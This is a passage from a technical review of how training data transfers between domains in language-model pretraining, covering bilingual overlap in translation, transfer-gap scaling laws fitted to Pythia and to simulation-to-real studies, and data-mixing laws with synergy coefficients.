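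Filtering tests the cause more directly, because researchers remove the overlap and measure how the skill changes. They can filter whole documents or, as in one line of work on medical text, single tokens. The test is only as reliable as the filter, and a good filter can take a lot of work. For *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French and looked for documents that mixed English with another language. A classifier that needs little compute scored the languages of each sentence and kept the documents whose mixture passed a threshold, about 5 per cent of the total. A large language model then checked these and confirmed about 2 per cent as bilingual.

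Such a filter can miss small amounts of a second language. Shao and colleagues measured mixture by entropy, which is 0 for a document in one language and highest when two languages have equal shares, and they set the limit at 0.1. A document reaches that limit when the second language makes up roughly 1 to 2 per cent of it, so a 1,000-word English article with ten French words could pass as purely English.

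They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters, each on English and one other language, using either the full data or the filtered data. For French, the filter removed only documents that also contained English and kept the rest. With the filtered data, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations. In a sample of translations from English into German, the filtered model answered in German only 44 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the unfiltered model, and most of its other answers were in English.

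Other abilities barely changed. On a test of choosing a sensible ending to a French passage, the two models scored 38.0 and 38.5 per cent. Some individual scores moved by almost 5 points, but in both directions. This evidence is less firm than the translation result because the models were weak at several of the tests, so removing the bilingual documents could not have lowered those scores much. On a French paraphrase test with two possible answers, for example, they scored between 48 and 54 per cent, which is close to guessing.

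### Incidental translations

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM could translate between many languages although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted the translations that had ended up in its training data by accident. They labelled the language of each of the 780 billion tokens in that data and picked out passages with stretches of both English and another language. Then they looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, using a separate model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

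About 1.4 per cent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 per cent contained at least one translated pair. There were over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, including thousands for even the rarest languages studied. This count is a lower bound because the search covered only whole-sentence pairs that included English. Briakou and colleagues read 100 of the English-French passages by hand and found only 5 errors. In most of the others, the text in one language was not a translation of the text in the other, and many of these contained quotations, references or unrelated text that happened to share a page.

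The French-English pairs mined from PaLM's training data were good enough to train a translation system on their own. Briakou and colleagues trained small systems from scratch on only these pairs. With 3.3 million pairs, the system scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. A system trained on only the 550,000 closest matches scored 36.3. Overlap could therefore explain PaLM's ability to translate French, but these results don't show that it did.

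To test that, they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data, removing translations, then other bilingual passages, and finally all other non-English text. Each time, they replaced what they removed with examples from the remaining groups to keep the total amount of data the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

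| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5 per cent of the training examples, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by 8 per cent. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores fell by 40 and 10 per cent. In that setting, the scores in the table's last two rows are identical at both sizes and for every group of languages. This looks like a copying error, so the scores without worked examples are the safer guide to the final steps.

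The bottom row is hard to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text kept almost three quarters of its translation score, but only for languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggested that the model may have used similarities between English and the other languages, which would be transfer, or learned from foreign text that the filter had missed. Larger models may simply be better at learning from small amounts of missed foreign text, in which case a filter that is good enough for a small model may not be for a large one.

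Counting overlap across languages can't distinguish transfer from hidden overlap either. In PaLM's data, the number of passages in a language correlated at 0.94 with both the number of bilingual passages and the number containing translations, so the link that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found between performance and training text could come partly from bilingual pages. Mixing languages deliberately has the same problem. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a model on nine languages without intentionally including translations, but the data still contained some.

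### When overlap is the mechanism

Whether overlap is a confound depends partly on the question. Stray Python in English text is a confound for a researcher who claims that English text teaches Python. But a developer who wants to know what a model trained on a real web collection will be able to do should include the stray Python's effects, because it is part of the collection. A developer who filters out a domain to keep a specialist model narrow has to consider both stray data and transfer from the remaining text. In the last scenario for the 0.3 per cent test, stray Python that made up 0.09 per cent of the text had the same effect as 0.3 per cent, because the rest of the text made it more valuable.

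Training three models, one on the overlap alone, one on everything else, and one on both, would show what role the overlap plays. If the overlap alone gives the full skill, the model has learned the target domain. If everything else gives it, the result is transfer. If only the combination does, the transfer happens through the overlap, and subtracting the overlap as contamination would remove the effect being studied. Python in the 2021 experiments may be such a case, since English made the added Python much more useful than it was on its own.

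Translation shows that the arrangement of the overlap matters as well as the amount. When Shao and colleagues restored only the translated documents, about 0.3 per cent of all the data, to their filtered collection, the BLEU score recovered from 9.8 to 20.2. Restoring the much larger set of documents in which people switched between languages without translating raised it only to 12.4. The filtered models could still match whole sentences by meaning but were worse at matching individual words. In a middle layer, the closest match in the other language was the right translation for 92.5 per cent of sentences, down from 93.7 per cent before filtering, and for 55.1 per cent of words, down from 68.7 per cent.

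Qorib and colleagues trained two models with 1.1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens that included the same translated sentences, changing only the sentences' positions. For the first model, each sentence came next to its translation. For the second, they shuffled the English sentences so that each foreign sentence came before an unrelated English one. A count of the foreign text would have been the same for both. With no examples in the prompt, the first model scored 21.95 BLEU from English to Indonesian and the second scored 1.98. From Indonesian to English, the scores were 27.48 and 14.69. They trained each model only once, but the difference is large.

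The timing of the overlap also affects whether the model keeps what it learned. When Qorib and colleagues put all the translations at the start of training, the model learned to translate and then lost the ability once that material ran out. Estimates of hidden overlap usually give a single percentage for a whole dataset, which doesn't show where in training the overlap occurs. The skill can also be limited to one direction. A model that finished its training on English-to-Indonesian pairs scored 44.19 in that direction and 0.07 from Indonesian to English.

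Comments may link English to code as neighbouring translations link two languages, since programmers often describe a function in English directly above its code. If so, the English inside Python files helps connect the two domains, as well as being a source of error in the measurements. A test could use Qorib and colleagues' design, training one model on ordinary code and another on the same code with its comments shuffled between files. The difference in how well the two models write code from English instructions would show what pairing comments with their code contributes.

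## Is there a limit to what more pretraining can transfer?

The 2021 law for effective data has no term for the amount of pretraining, so it can't show whether a developer who kept adding English would keep improving a model's Python, or whether the gains would run out. Another scaling law does include the amount of pretraining, and it has a term for the point at which the gains run out:

L(p, f) = (A·p^(-α) + G)·f^(-β) + E

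L is the loss on the target domain, p is the amount of pretraining, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data from the target domain. The other letters are fitted constants. α and β are unrelated to the exponents with the same names in the 2021 law.

### What each term does

More pretraining shrinks the loss term A·p^(-α) towards zero, but it cannot reduce G, the transfer gap. The factor f^(-β) multiplies both terms, so more fine-tuning data reduces both. E is the loss of an ideal predictor on the target domain.

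With unlimited pretraining, the loss is G·f^(-β) + E, where f is the amount of fine-tuning data, so only more fine-tuning data can lower it. With unlimited fine-tuning data, the loss is E regardless of pretraining. If G is zero, enough pretraining brings the loss down to E even when there is little fine-tuning data.

The formula comes from computer vision. In *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) pretrained image-recognition networks on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned them on photographs. They found that the benefit of more synthetic images levelled off, while the error kept falling as a power law in the number of photographs, whatever the pretraining. Multiplying the two effects was the simplest way to fit both observations. Earlier theoretical work had added them, but it assumed that part of the network stays frozen during fine-tuning. Mikami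 and colleagues retrained the whole network, so enough photographs could correct any error left over from pretraining.

For one pair of tasks, Mikami and colleagues fitted a gap of 0.478 and a pretraining term of n^(-0.544), where n is the number of synthetic images and the factor A has been moved outside the brackets. At 64,000 images, the number they used in most experiments, the pretraining term is about 0.002. More images of the same kind could lower the error by less than 1 per cent, so a developer would do better to change the images. Showing several objects per scene and randomizing the lighting and background reduced the gap. Adding textures to the objects did not, and they suspected that the networks had learned to recognize the textures instead of the shapes.

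### Five target datasets

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI fitted the formula to Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies, or checkpoints, at many points during pretraining on the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. He took 15 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, from 537 million to 299 billion tokens of pretraining. He fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, 750 runs in total, and stopped each run when the model no longer improved.

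One dataset was a set of biographies from an invented world, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the output of a simulation. The others were recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the energy company Enron, and the genome of a house cat. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted constants, gives the loss above E that would remain after unlimited pretraining and 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning, the most Barnett used.

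| Target data | G | 95% interval for G | β | E | G·f^(-β) at f = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.570 | 2.34 to 3.05 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.09 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.95 to 1.98 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.54 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

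The intervals are narrow enough to separate the biographies and the textbook from the other three. The gap for mathematics may be zero, but this is weak evidence of transfer between domains. The papers were newer than the Pile, but the Pile contains many older papers of the same kind. It also contains the Enron emails themselves, yet their gap is larger than the one for mathematics.

The fits also imply that more pretraining would have helped this model little. By the last checkpoint, the pretraining term for the biographies had shrunk to 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57. With 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, unlimited further pretraining would lower the loss by at most 0.05 on any of the five datasets. Barnett used such comparisons to decide how to divide a budget, favoring pretraining where the gap is small and collecting target data where it is large.

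### The cat genome and the invented biographies

Barnett had expected a large gap for the cat genome, since DNA looks nothing like the text of the Pile. Its gap was 0.548, about a fifth of that for the biographies, which are ordinary English. He attributed this to the genome's high E of 2.677, which he took to mean that the sequence is close to random and has little structure to learn. A dataset of random digits would be an extreme case. Once a model had learned that every digit is equally likely, more target data could not help it, so the gap would be close to zero even though the model had learned nothing useful.

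The fitted constants support this reading. With a single token of fine-tuning data, the loss after unlimited pretraining is G + E, which is 3.23 for the genome and 3.11 for the biographies, so the pretrained model is about equally bad at both. In the fit, most of the genome's loss comes from randomness (E), while most of the biographies' loss comes from things the model could still learn (G), such as the invented names and history. G is therefore better understood as how much target data can still teach an extensively pretrained model than as a measure of the distance between two domains.

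The fit's division of the loss between G and E depends on what would happen with unlimited target data, which Barnett estimated from at most 1,100 tokens. A model can't learn much about a genome from so few tokens, so some of the genome's apparent randomness may be structure that would take far more data to learn. The division is also uncertain for the biographies. Barnett tested how well several formulas predicted runs outside the range used for fitting, and a version without E did as well as the full formula, with a typical error of 0.126 for both. The biographies therefore hardly constrain E, and attributing any of E's share of the loss to G instead would change the gap.

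### The data multiplier this law implies

The gap law can also express pretraining as a factor that multiplies the fine-tuning data, as the 2021 law does. Suppose a pretrained model has f1 tokens of fine-tuning data, and a model without pretraining needs f2 tokens to reach the same loss. Barnett counts p in training steps and adds one, so that p = 1 means no pretraining and the pretraining term is simply A. The two losses are equal when

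(A + G)·f2^(-β) + E = (G + A·p^(-α))·f1^(-β) + E

E cancels, and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of data gives

f2/f1 = ((A + G)/(G + A·p^(-α)))^(1/β)

The solution printed in the paper is different:

f2 = (f1^β·(A + G·p^(-α))/(A + G))^(1/β)

The fraction is upside down, and p^(-α) multiplies G instead of A. If this version were right, pretraining would always reduce the effective data, by about 7 per cent for the biographies. It is probably a mistake, because it does not follow from the equation printed just before it, which matches the one above. The fitted constants are unaffected, because Barnett fitted the formula for the loss directly.

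The corrected multiplier is still not usable. The table gives its value for the last checkpoint (143,000 steps) relative to no pretraining and to the earliest checkpoint (256 steps).

| Target data | Multiplier over no pretraining | Multiplier over 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 10^54 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Statistics textbook | 5 × 10^16 | 260,000 |
| Invented biographies | 4 × 10^16 | 5,400 |
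| Enron emails | 10^15 | 1.2 million |
| Cat genome | 2 × 10^8 | 50 |

One reason is that β is small, which makes the exponent 1/β large. With the fitted β of 0.059 for mathematics, halving the loss above E is equivalent to training on about 127,000 times as much data, whereas it would be equivalent to eight times as much if β were one third. Small errors in β therefore cause huge errors in the multiplier. For the biographies, moving β from one end of its 95 per cent interval to the other, with the other constants fixed, changes the multiplier by a factor of about 50 million.

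Barnett also never fine-tuned a model without pretraining, so the first column relies on extrapolating the formula from 256 steps down to none. For the biographies with one token of data, this gives a loss of about 287, whereas a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8. Mikami and colleagues warned that A and α are hard to estimate separately, since different pairs of values can give almost identical curves once there is plenty of pretraining. This matters little for G, which describes the curve at large amounts of pretraining, but the multiplier depends directly on A.

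The 2021 law gives a multiplier of about 76,000 for a model of 2.8 billion parameters pretrained on English and fine-tuned on 1,100 tokens of Python. That number is based on a comparison with models that Hernandez and colleagues actually trained from scratch, so comparing it with the numbers in the table wouldn't show which domain transfers better.

The two laws also predict different behavior for the multiplier. In the gap law, the multiplier does not depend on f, because β is the same with and without pretraining. Its upper limit is ((A + G)/G)^(1/β). In the 2021 law, the multiplier falls as fine-tuning data grows and has no upper limit as models grow. Training models from scratch and from several checkpoints on a wide range of target data would show which law is right. Neither law can describe ossification.

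### What the gap leaves out

Barnett tried to include model size, but he could not do enough runs to fit a formula with three variables, so he kept it fixed. The gap law has no term for the size penalty, which sets a floor on a model's loss even in its own pretraining domain, so the penalty's effect ends up in the fitted values of G and E. Part of any measured gap may therefore come from the model being small.

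Mikami and colleagues did vary size, using five networks of 18 to 152 layers, and found that the gap, G, shrank roughly as a power law as the networks grew. Barnett suggested that the same might be true of language models. But if G includes the size penalty, it would shrink with size even if larger models were no better at transferring what they learned. Measuring G at each size for a target from the pretraining domain would show how much of the decrease is due to size alone.

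The fine-tuning datasets also span a narrow range of sizes. Barnett gives them as 10 to 1,100 tokens, but elsewhere calls the units data points. If each point were a passage of up to 256 tokens, the largest dataset would have at most about 280,000 tokens, which is still small compared with the datasets developers use for fine-tuning.

### Simulation and robotics

Researchers in the physical sciences have tested the law over a wider range of target data, because they often have many cheap simulations and few costly measurements. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, pretrained networks on the simulated properties of about 70,000 polymers and fine-tuned them on laboratory measurements. For density, with n simulated and m measured polymers, they found

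error = (0.0192 + 0.338·n^(-0.265))·m^(-0.239) + 0.0535

They calculated that, with 71,068 simulated and 601 measured polymers, one more measurement reduced the error as much as 221 more simulations. This ratio is more useful than the one Barnett's constants give, because it describes a small change within the range of the data. The formula implies that unlimited simulation would lower the error by only about 6 per cent, from 0.061 to 0.058.

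Minami and colleagues also fitted the same property separately, with the number of measurements held constant, and from that fit they expected the error to approach zero as simulations increased. The estimated limit therefore depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. For refractive index the fitted gap was also practically zero, but the printed exponent on simulated data was only 0.0145. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 10^20 times as many simulations, so a gap of zero does not mean that more pretraining is worthwhile. For thermal conductivity the error fell quickly up to about 10,000 simulated polymers and then levelled off.

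*Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to all 2,623 pairs of 43 simulated and 61 measured properties. Significant scaling appeared for some pairs but not others, so a single result for simulation-to-laboratory transfer would be misleading.

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fits a different formula, with no transfer gap, to vision models of 2.5 million to 38 million parameters. It adds separate penalties for limited pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, so extra pretraining would lower the error by the same amount however much fine-tuning data there was. Minami and colleagues found that extra polymer simulations helped less when there were more measurements, which counts against this prediction.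 But the additive formula includes model size, which the gap law lacks.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found the same levelling off in robotics, though they did not fit G. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, they trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position. With 10 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised it from 10 to 19. To run larger tests, they replaced the real robot with a second simulator, and the gains from simulated data eventually stopped unless they also added data from the target. A gap multiplied by f^(-β) would level off in the same way, although Wei and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data during training instead of pretraining on one.

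Making two domains look more alike does not always improve transfer. In the same study, perfectly realistic images in the simulated data made the robot perform worse. The physics still differed between the two settings, so the robot needed different actions in each, and with identical images it could no longer tell them apart.

The gap might also change with the amount of data, although the law assumes it doesn't. *UniWAM* (2026) describes robot models pretrained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with or without an equal amount of video filmed from a person's viewpoint. Differences between humans and robots seemed to hinder learning at the smaller scales, but the results suggested that larger datasets might overcome them. Model size may matter too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, lists a company's study of over 270,000 hours of robot data in which small models stopped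 improving, but the study appeared only in a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, pretrained a model on six sets of simulations of airflow around cars and wings, then fine-tuned it on four others. A model trained from scratch needed 8 to 16 times as many examples to reach the same error, and the results improved with model size and with the variety of the pretraining data. They did not fit a gap. Their results on simulations of a passenger plane show why testing without fine-tuning can mislead. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model had a higher error than an untrained one, 0.90 against 0.81. After fine-tuning on eight examples, its error was 0.33, compared with 0.63 for the model trained from scratch on the same eight.

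## Which training domains help which abilities when data are mixed?

The transfer laws describe a model that trains on one domain and then on another. Most developers mix web pages, books, code and scientific papers from the start, and must choose each one's share. A data-mixing law predicts a model's loss on each target domain from the number of parameters, N, the number of training tokens, D, and the domains' shares of those tokens. A developer can fit the law to many small models trained on different mixtures, then calculate the best mixture for a large model that they can train only once. The fitted constants also describe transfer, because they show how the loss on one domain depends on the shares of the others.

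### The additive and joint laws

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added one term to the usual scaling law:

L = L_inf + 1/(C_1·h_1^(g_1) + C_2·h_2^(g_2) + ...) + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b)

The shares h_1, h_2 and so on add up to 1. The constant C_i measures how useful domain i is for the target, and g_i sets how quickly that usefulness levels off as the share grows. Each target domain has its own set of constants.

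Suppose the target is Python, the mixture contains only web pages and code, C is 1 for web pages and 4 for code, and both exponents are one half. The new term then adds 1 to the loss on Python with no code in the mixture, 0.72 with 1 per cent code and 0.35 with 25 per cent. If web pages did nothing for Python, their C would be 0, and the formula would give an infinite loss for a model trained only on web pages. A positive C for web pages can therefore come from transfer, hidden overlap or both, and the formula does not separate the two.

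In the additive law, the mixture term does not depend on the number of parameters N or tokens D, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the domain shares, so the gain from more parameters or tokens depends on the mixture, and the best mixture can change with scale. For seven domains, the joint law has 33 constants and the additive law has 19.

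Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive and joint laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They trained these models on mixtures of the seven domains in SlimPajama, an open dataset of web pages, books, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. They then used the laws to predict the losses of larger models on mixtures left out of the fit. At 3 billion parameters, the average error was 1.39 per cent of the loss for the additive law and 1.30 per cent for the joint law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, but its error on Wikipedia was 4.45 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for the joint law.

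They also trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used the mixture that the additive law predicted would minimize the average loss over the seven domains, and another used the mixture it predicted would minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not part of the training data. The other two used equal shares and SlimPajama's own proportions. In the table, CORE is the median score on a collection of language tasks, and the first three columns of numbers are percentages of the training tokens.

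| Mixture | Web pages | Stack Exchange | Code | CORE | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average loss | 37.2 | 17.9 | 8.0 | 56 | 32 | 40 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 64.7 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 58 | 37 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 28.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 53 | 30 | 40 |
| SlimPajama's proportions | 78.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 52 | 25 | 43 |

The OpenHermes mixture did best overall and beat SlimPajama's proportions by a large margin on MMLU. On several other tests, including two of common sense, the four models scored within a point or two of each other. The experiment tests the law's choice of mixture but not its predicted loss, because the learning rate decayed in these runs but was constant in the runs used to fit the law. In a smaller experiment with four domains, the best mixture was almost the same under either schedule.

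The small runs together used about four times as much compute as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the method saves compute only when the final model is much larger or the developer fits the law with fewer runs. Shukor and colleagues found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit the law.

Shukor and colleagues' results contain some evidence that domains affect each other. An earlier law, by Ge and colleagues, predicts the loss on a domain from that domain's share of the data and ignores how the rest is divided among the others. On four domains, its errors were about four to nine times as large as the additive law's, though some of the difference may come from the shape of the formula. When Shukor and colleagues calculated the best mixture for a single training domain, it was usually almost entirely that domain, which agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' advice to train on the domain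 of interest where possible.

The additive law is a weak guide to specialist models. The mixtures used to fit it gave each domain at least 10 per cent of the tokens, so a model trained on no code falls outside the data. The mixture term also doesn't shrink with more training. Under the law, a model trained on 1 per cent code has the same penalty on Python after 100 trillion tokens as after 100 billion, even though 100 trillion tokens would include a trillion tokens of code.

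### Why the loss on one domain depends on the others

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) derived a mixing law by treating each domain as a collection of skills, of which a few are very common and most are rare. They assumed that all domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, while each rare skill belongs to one domain.

A model of a given size can learn only a limited number of skills, and training favours those that reduce the loss most. If a developer doubles the share of code and cuts the share of books, each rare code skill comes up twice as often. Some of these skills then become worth learning in place of rare skills from other domains, so the loss on Wikipedia can rise even though Wikipedia's share has not changed.

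Limited capacity does not explain everything. If it were the only effect, the best way to minimize the average loss over seven domains would be to train on equal amounts of each, because training already minimizes the loss weighted by the shares. Shukor and colleagues' best mixture instead gave Stack Exchange more than twice as much as code. Dai and Zheng therefore added a second effect. Even a skill that the model has capacity for retains some error, which shrinks as the model trains on more examples of it. This error falls more slowly in some domains than in others, so the harder domains should get extra weight. The resulting loss on domain i is

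L_i = c_i·x_i^(-b_i) + A_i·(D·h_i)^(-a_i) + E_i

where x_i is the number of domain i's skills that the model learns, which depends on N and on all the shares. The second term depends only on the number of tokens from domain i. Unlike the additive law's mixture term, both parts of the penalty disappear with unlimited parameters and data.

Dai and Zheng proved their result for linear regression, a much simpler model than a transformer, so the case for applying it to language models depends on how well it fits them. They used 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, their formula had an average error of 1.5 per cent with 85 constants, compared with 2.2 per cent for the additive law with 595.

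They also fitted the formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with 700 million. That model had a lower loss than one trained on the additive law's mixture. In a second test, they fitted the formula to models with 122 million parameters and chose a mixture for one with 1 billion. Its loss matched that of a model trained on the mixture from Shukor and colleagues, who had used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to find theirs.

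In this theory, domains help each other only through the common skills, and Dai and Zheng assume that every model is large enough to learn all of them. Changing the mixture can therefore shift capacity from one domain to another, but a model cannot learn anything specific to mathematics from code. The good fit suggests this is a reasonable approximation for predicting loss when a model trains on some data from every domain. The formula does not apply when a domain's share is zero, because its second term becomes infinite, and Dai and Zheng left such cases out of the fit. They also say their framework does not yet cover unseen domains or benchmark scores.

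*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives some support to the idea of limited capacity. When models of several sizes were trained on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge, the loss on each domain fell with model size, but at different rates. The proposed explanation is that the share of parameters serving each domain changes as models grow, which would make the best mixture depend on model size.

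### When the target domain is scarce

Both laws from Shukor and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of fresh data from each domain. A developer who wants a model for a small language or a narrow field may have only 50 million tokens and must either repeat them many times or give them a tiny share of training. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Most of the experiments mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English, and others repeated the design with French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

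If T is the number of distinct target tokens, the model sees them r = h·D/T times. With too many repetitions, the loss on new German text rose because the model was memorizing its German data. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. In earlier work on training with a single source, about four repetitions were nearly as good as fresh data, and many developers treat that as a limit. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the English data, which provides new text throughout training.

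With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5 per cent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million. Both shares amount to about 20 repetitions of the German data, because each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter and the larger one therefore trained for longer. At a given share, larger models began to overfit sooner, but they always reached a lower loss before that happened.

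With this little German data, the best model for predicting German was trained on more than 90 per cent English. A developer who follows the same recipe to build a specialist model for a data-poor field ends up with a mostly general model.

Sedova and colleagues' law replaces the number of tokens with an effective amount:

D_eff = (1 - h)·D + τ·T·(1 + r_1·(1 - e^(-(r - 1)/r_1)))

L = L_inf + A·D_eff^(-a) + c·h

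The first part of D_eff counts the general data. The second counts the target data, with each repetition worth less than the one before. If r_1 were 10, for example, 20 repetitions would count as 9.5, and the count could never exceed 11. The last term of L is a penalty that rises with the target data's share.

The constant τ is the number of general tokens that one fresh target token is worth. This exchange rate is fixed, whereas in the 2021 law the rate between English and Python changed with the amount of Python. General tokens also never lose value. Taken literally, the law therefore implies that enough English would bring the loss on German down to L_inf with hardly any German, a transfer gap of zero. Barnett's fits gave sizeable gaps for several targets, so the law probably fails somewhere beyond the range of these runs.

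Within that range the law works fairly well. Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. They measured the fit by R², the share of variation in the results that a formula accounts for, and gave more weight to runs with much repetition. The law reached 0.95 for German and 0.88 for mathematics, while a version that treated repeated tokens as new reached 0.78 for both. When they fitted the law to the smaller models and predicted the largest, its advantage was small, at 0.65 against 0.59 for German.

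Its recommendations were less precise than these fits suggest. Compared with the best mixture in the experiments, the recommended mixture would waste 26 per cent of the training tokens in the median case and at least 76 per cent in the worst tenth of cases. The version that ignored repetition wasted 88 per cent in the median case.

Sedova and colleagues trained a model on general web text and two scarce domains, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They set the number of repetitions for each scarce domain as if the other were absent, and this model beat the best one from a search over mixtures proportional to the two datasets' sizes. These two domains therefore seem to interact little, but other pairs may interact more. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared several mixing methods and found that none consistently beat equal shares. They traced this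 to formulas that leave out interactions between domains. Their comparison predates Shukor and colleagues' laws, so it does not cover them.

### Synergy coefficients

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated how each training domain affects benchmark performance. They used 52 existing open models with published training mixtures, from six families and ranging from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and web pages) and tested every model on 11 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP (short Python problems), GSM8K (school math word problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

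Many of the models are too small to solve such problems, and 55 per cent of them scored zero on HumanEval. For five of the benchmarks, Hamidieh and colleagues therefore measured how well a model predicts the correct answer, in bits per byte. This is the loss in different units, and it correlates only loosely with the share of problems solved, with a rank correlation of -0.54 on HumanEval and -0.39 on MBPP.

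Their starting point was the ordinary scaling law, fitted separately to each benchmark. It ignores domains, so they multiplied its data term by a factor for each one:

L = L_inf + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b) · (h_1·D)^(-γ_1·h_1) · (h_2·D)^(-γ_2·h_2) · ...

The number γ_k is the synergy coefficient of domain k for the benchmark. Collecting the powers of D gives an exponent of b + γ_1·h_1 + γ_2·h_2 + … instead of b. Benchmark performance improves faster with more data than the domain-blind exponent implies if the coefficient is positive, and more slowly if it is negative, which Hamidieh and colleagues call interference. The table gives the fitted coefficients for three benchmarks.

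| Training domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
| Code | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.88 |
| Science | -0.08 | -0.01 | -0.22 |
| Questions and answers | +0.05 | -0.02 | +0.14 |
| Encyclopedias | -0.69 | +0.24 | -0.10 |
| Web pages | -0.45 | -0.23 | -0.09 |
| Books | -0.90 | -0.67 | -0.32 |

Moving 10 per cent of the tokens from web pages to code raises the exponent for HumanEval by about 0.09, and moving them to mathematics raises it by 0.18. MBPP shows the same pattern, with coefficients of +1.44 for mathematics and +0.59 for code. Before fitting, Hamidieh and colleagues converted each benchmark's results to a common scale based on how the 52 models ranked, so a coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed change in loss and can't be compared between benchmarks. For example, the larger coefficient for code on IFEval (+0.88) than on MBPP doesn't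 mean that code helps a model follow instructions more than it helps it write Python.

Surprisingly, mathematics has a larger coefficient than code on a programming test. Overlap between the two domains may explain some of this, because the mathematics data include the Algebraic Stack, a collection of source code for mathematical work. Mathematics also never makes up more than a few per cent of any model's training data, so its coefficient is estimated from small differences in share.

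Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to the models trained on each mixture. With the full version of Dolma, an open training collection, the data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45, which means that halving the data penalty takes about 5 times as many tokens. Without code, the exponent fell to 0.18, and halving the penalty takes about 47 times as many. HumanEval tests Python, so much of this drop comes from removing the target domain rather than from losing transfer. Transfer accounts for at most the improvement that remained without code, and some of that may come from stray code in the other domains.

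The two exponents are also uncertain because larger models usually train on more tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and data. Across the 52 models, the best estimate of b varied tenfold with almost no change in the quality of the fit. The ordering of the curves is more certain, since models trained without code did worse on HumanEval at every size.

### Pairs of domains

A second version of the law adds a term for each pair of domains, which changes the effective amount of data:

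log D_eff = log D + the sum over pairs of (γ_k + γ_m)·σ_km·min(log(1 + D_k), log(1 + D_m))

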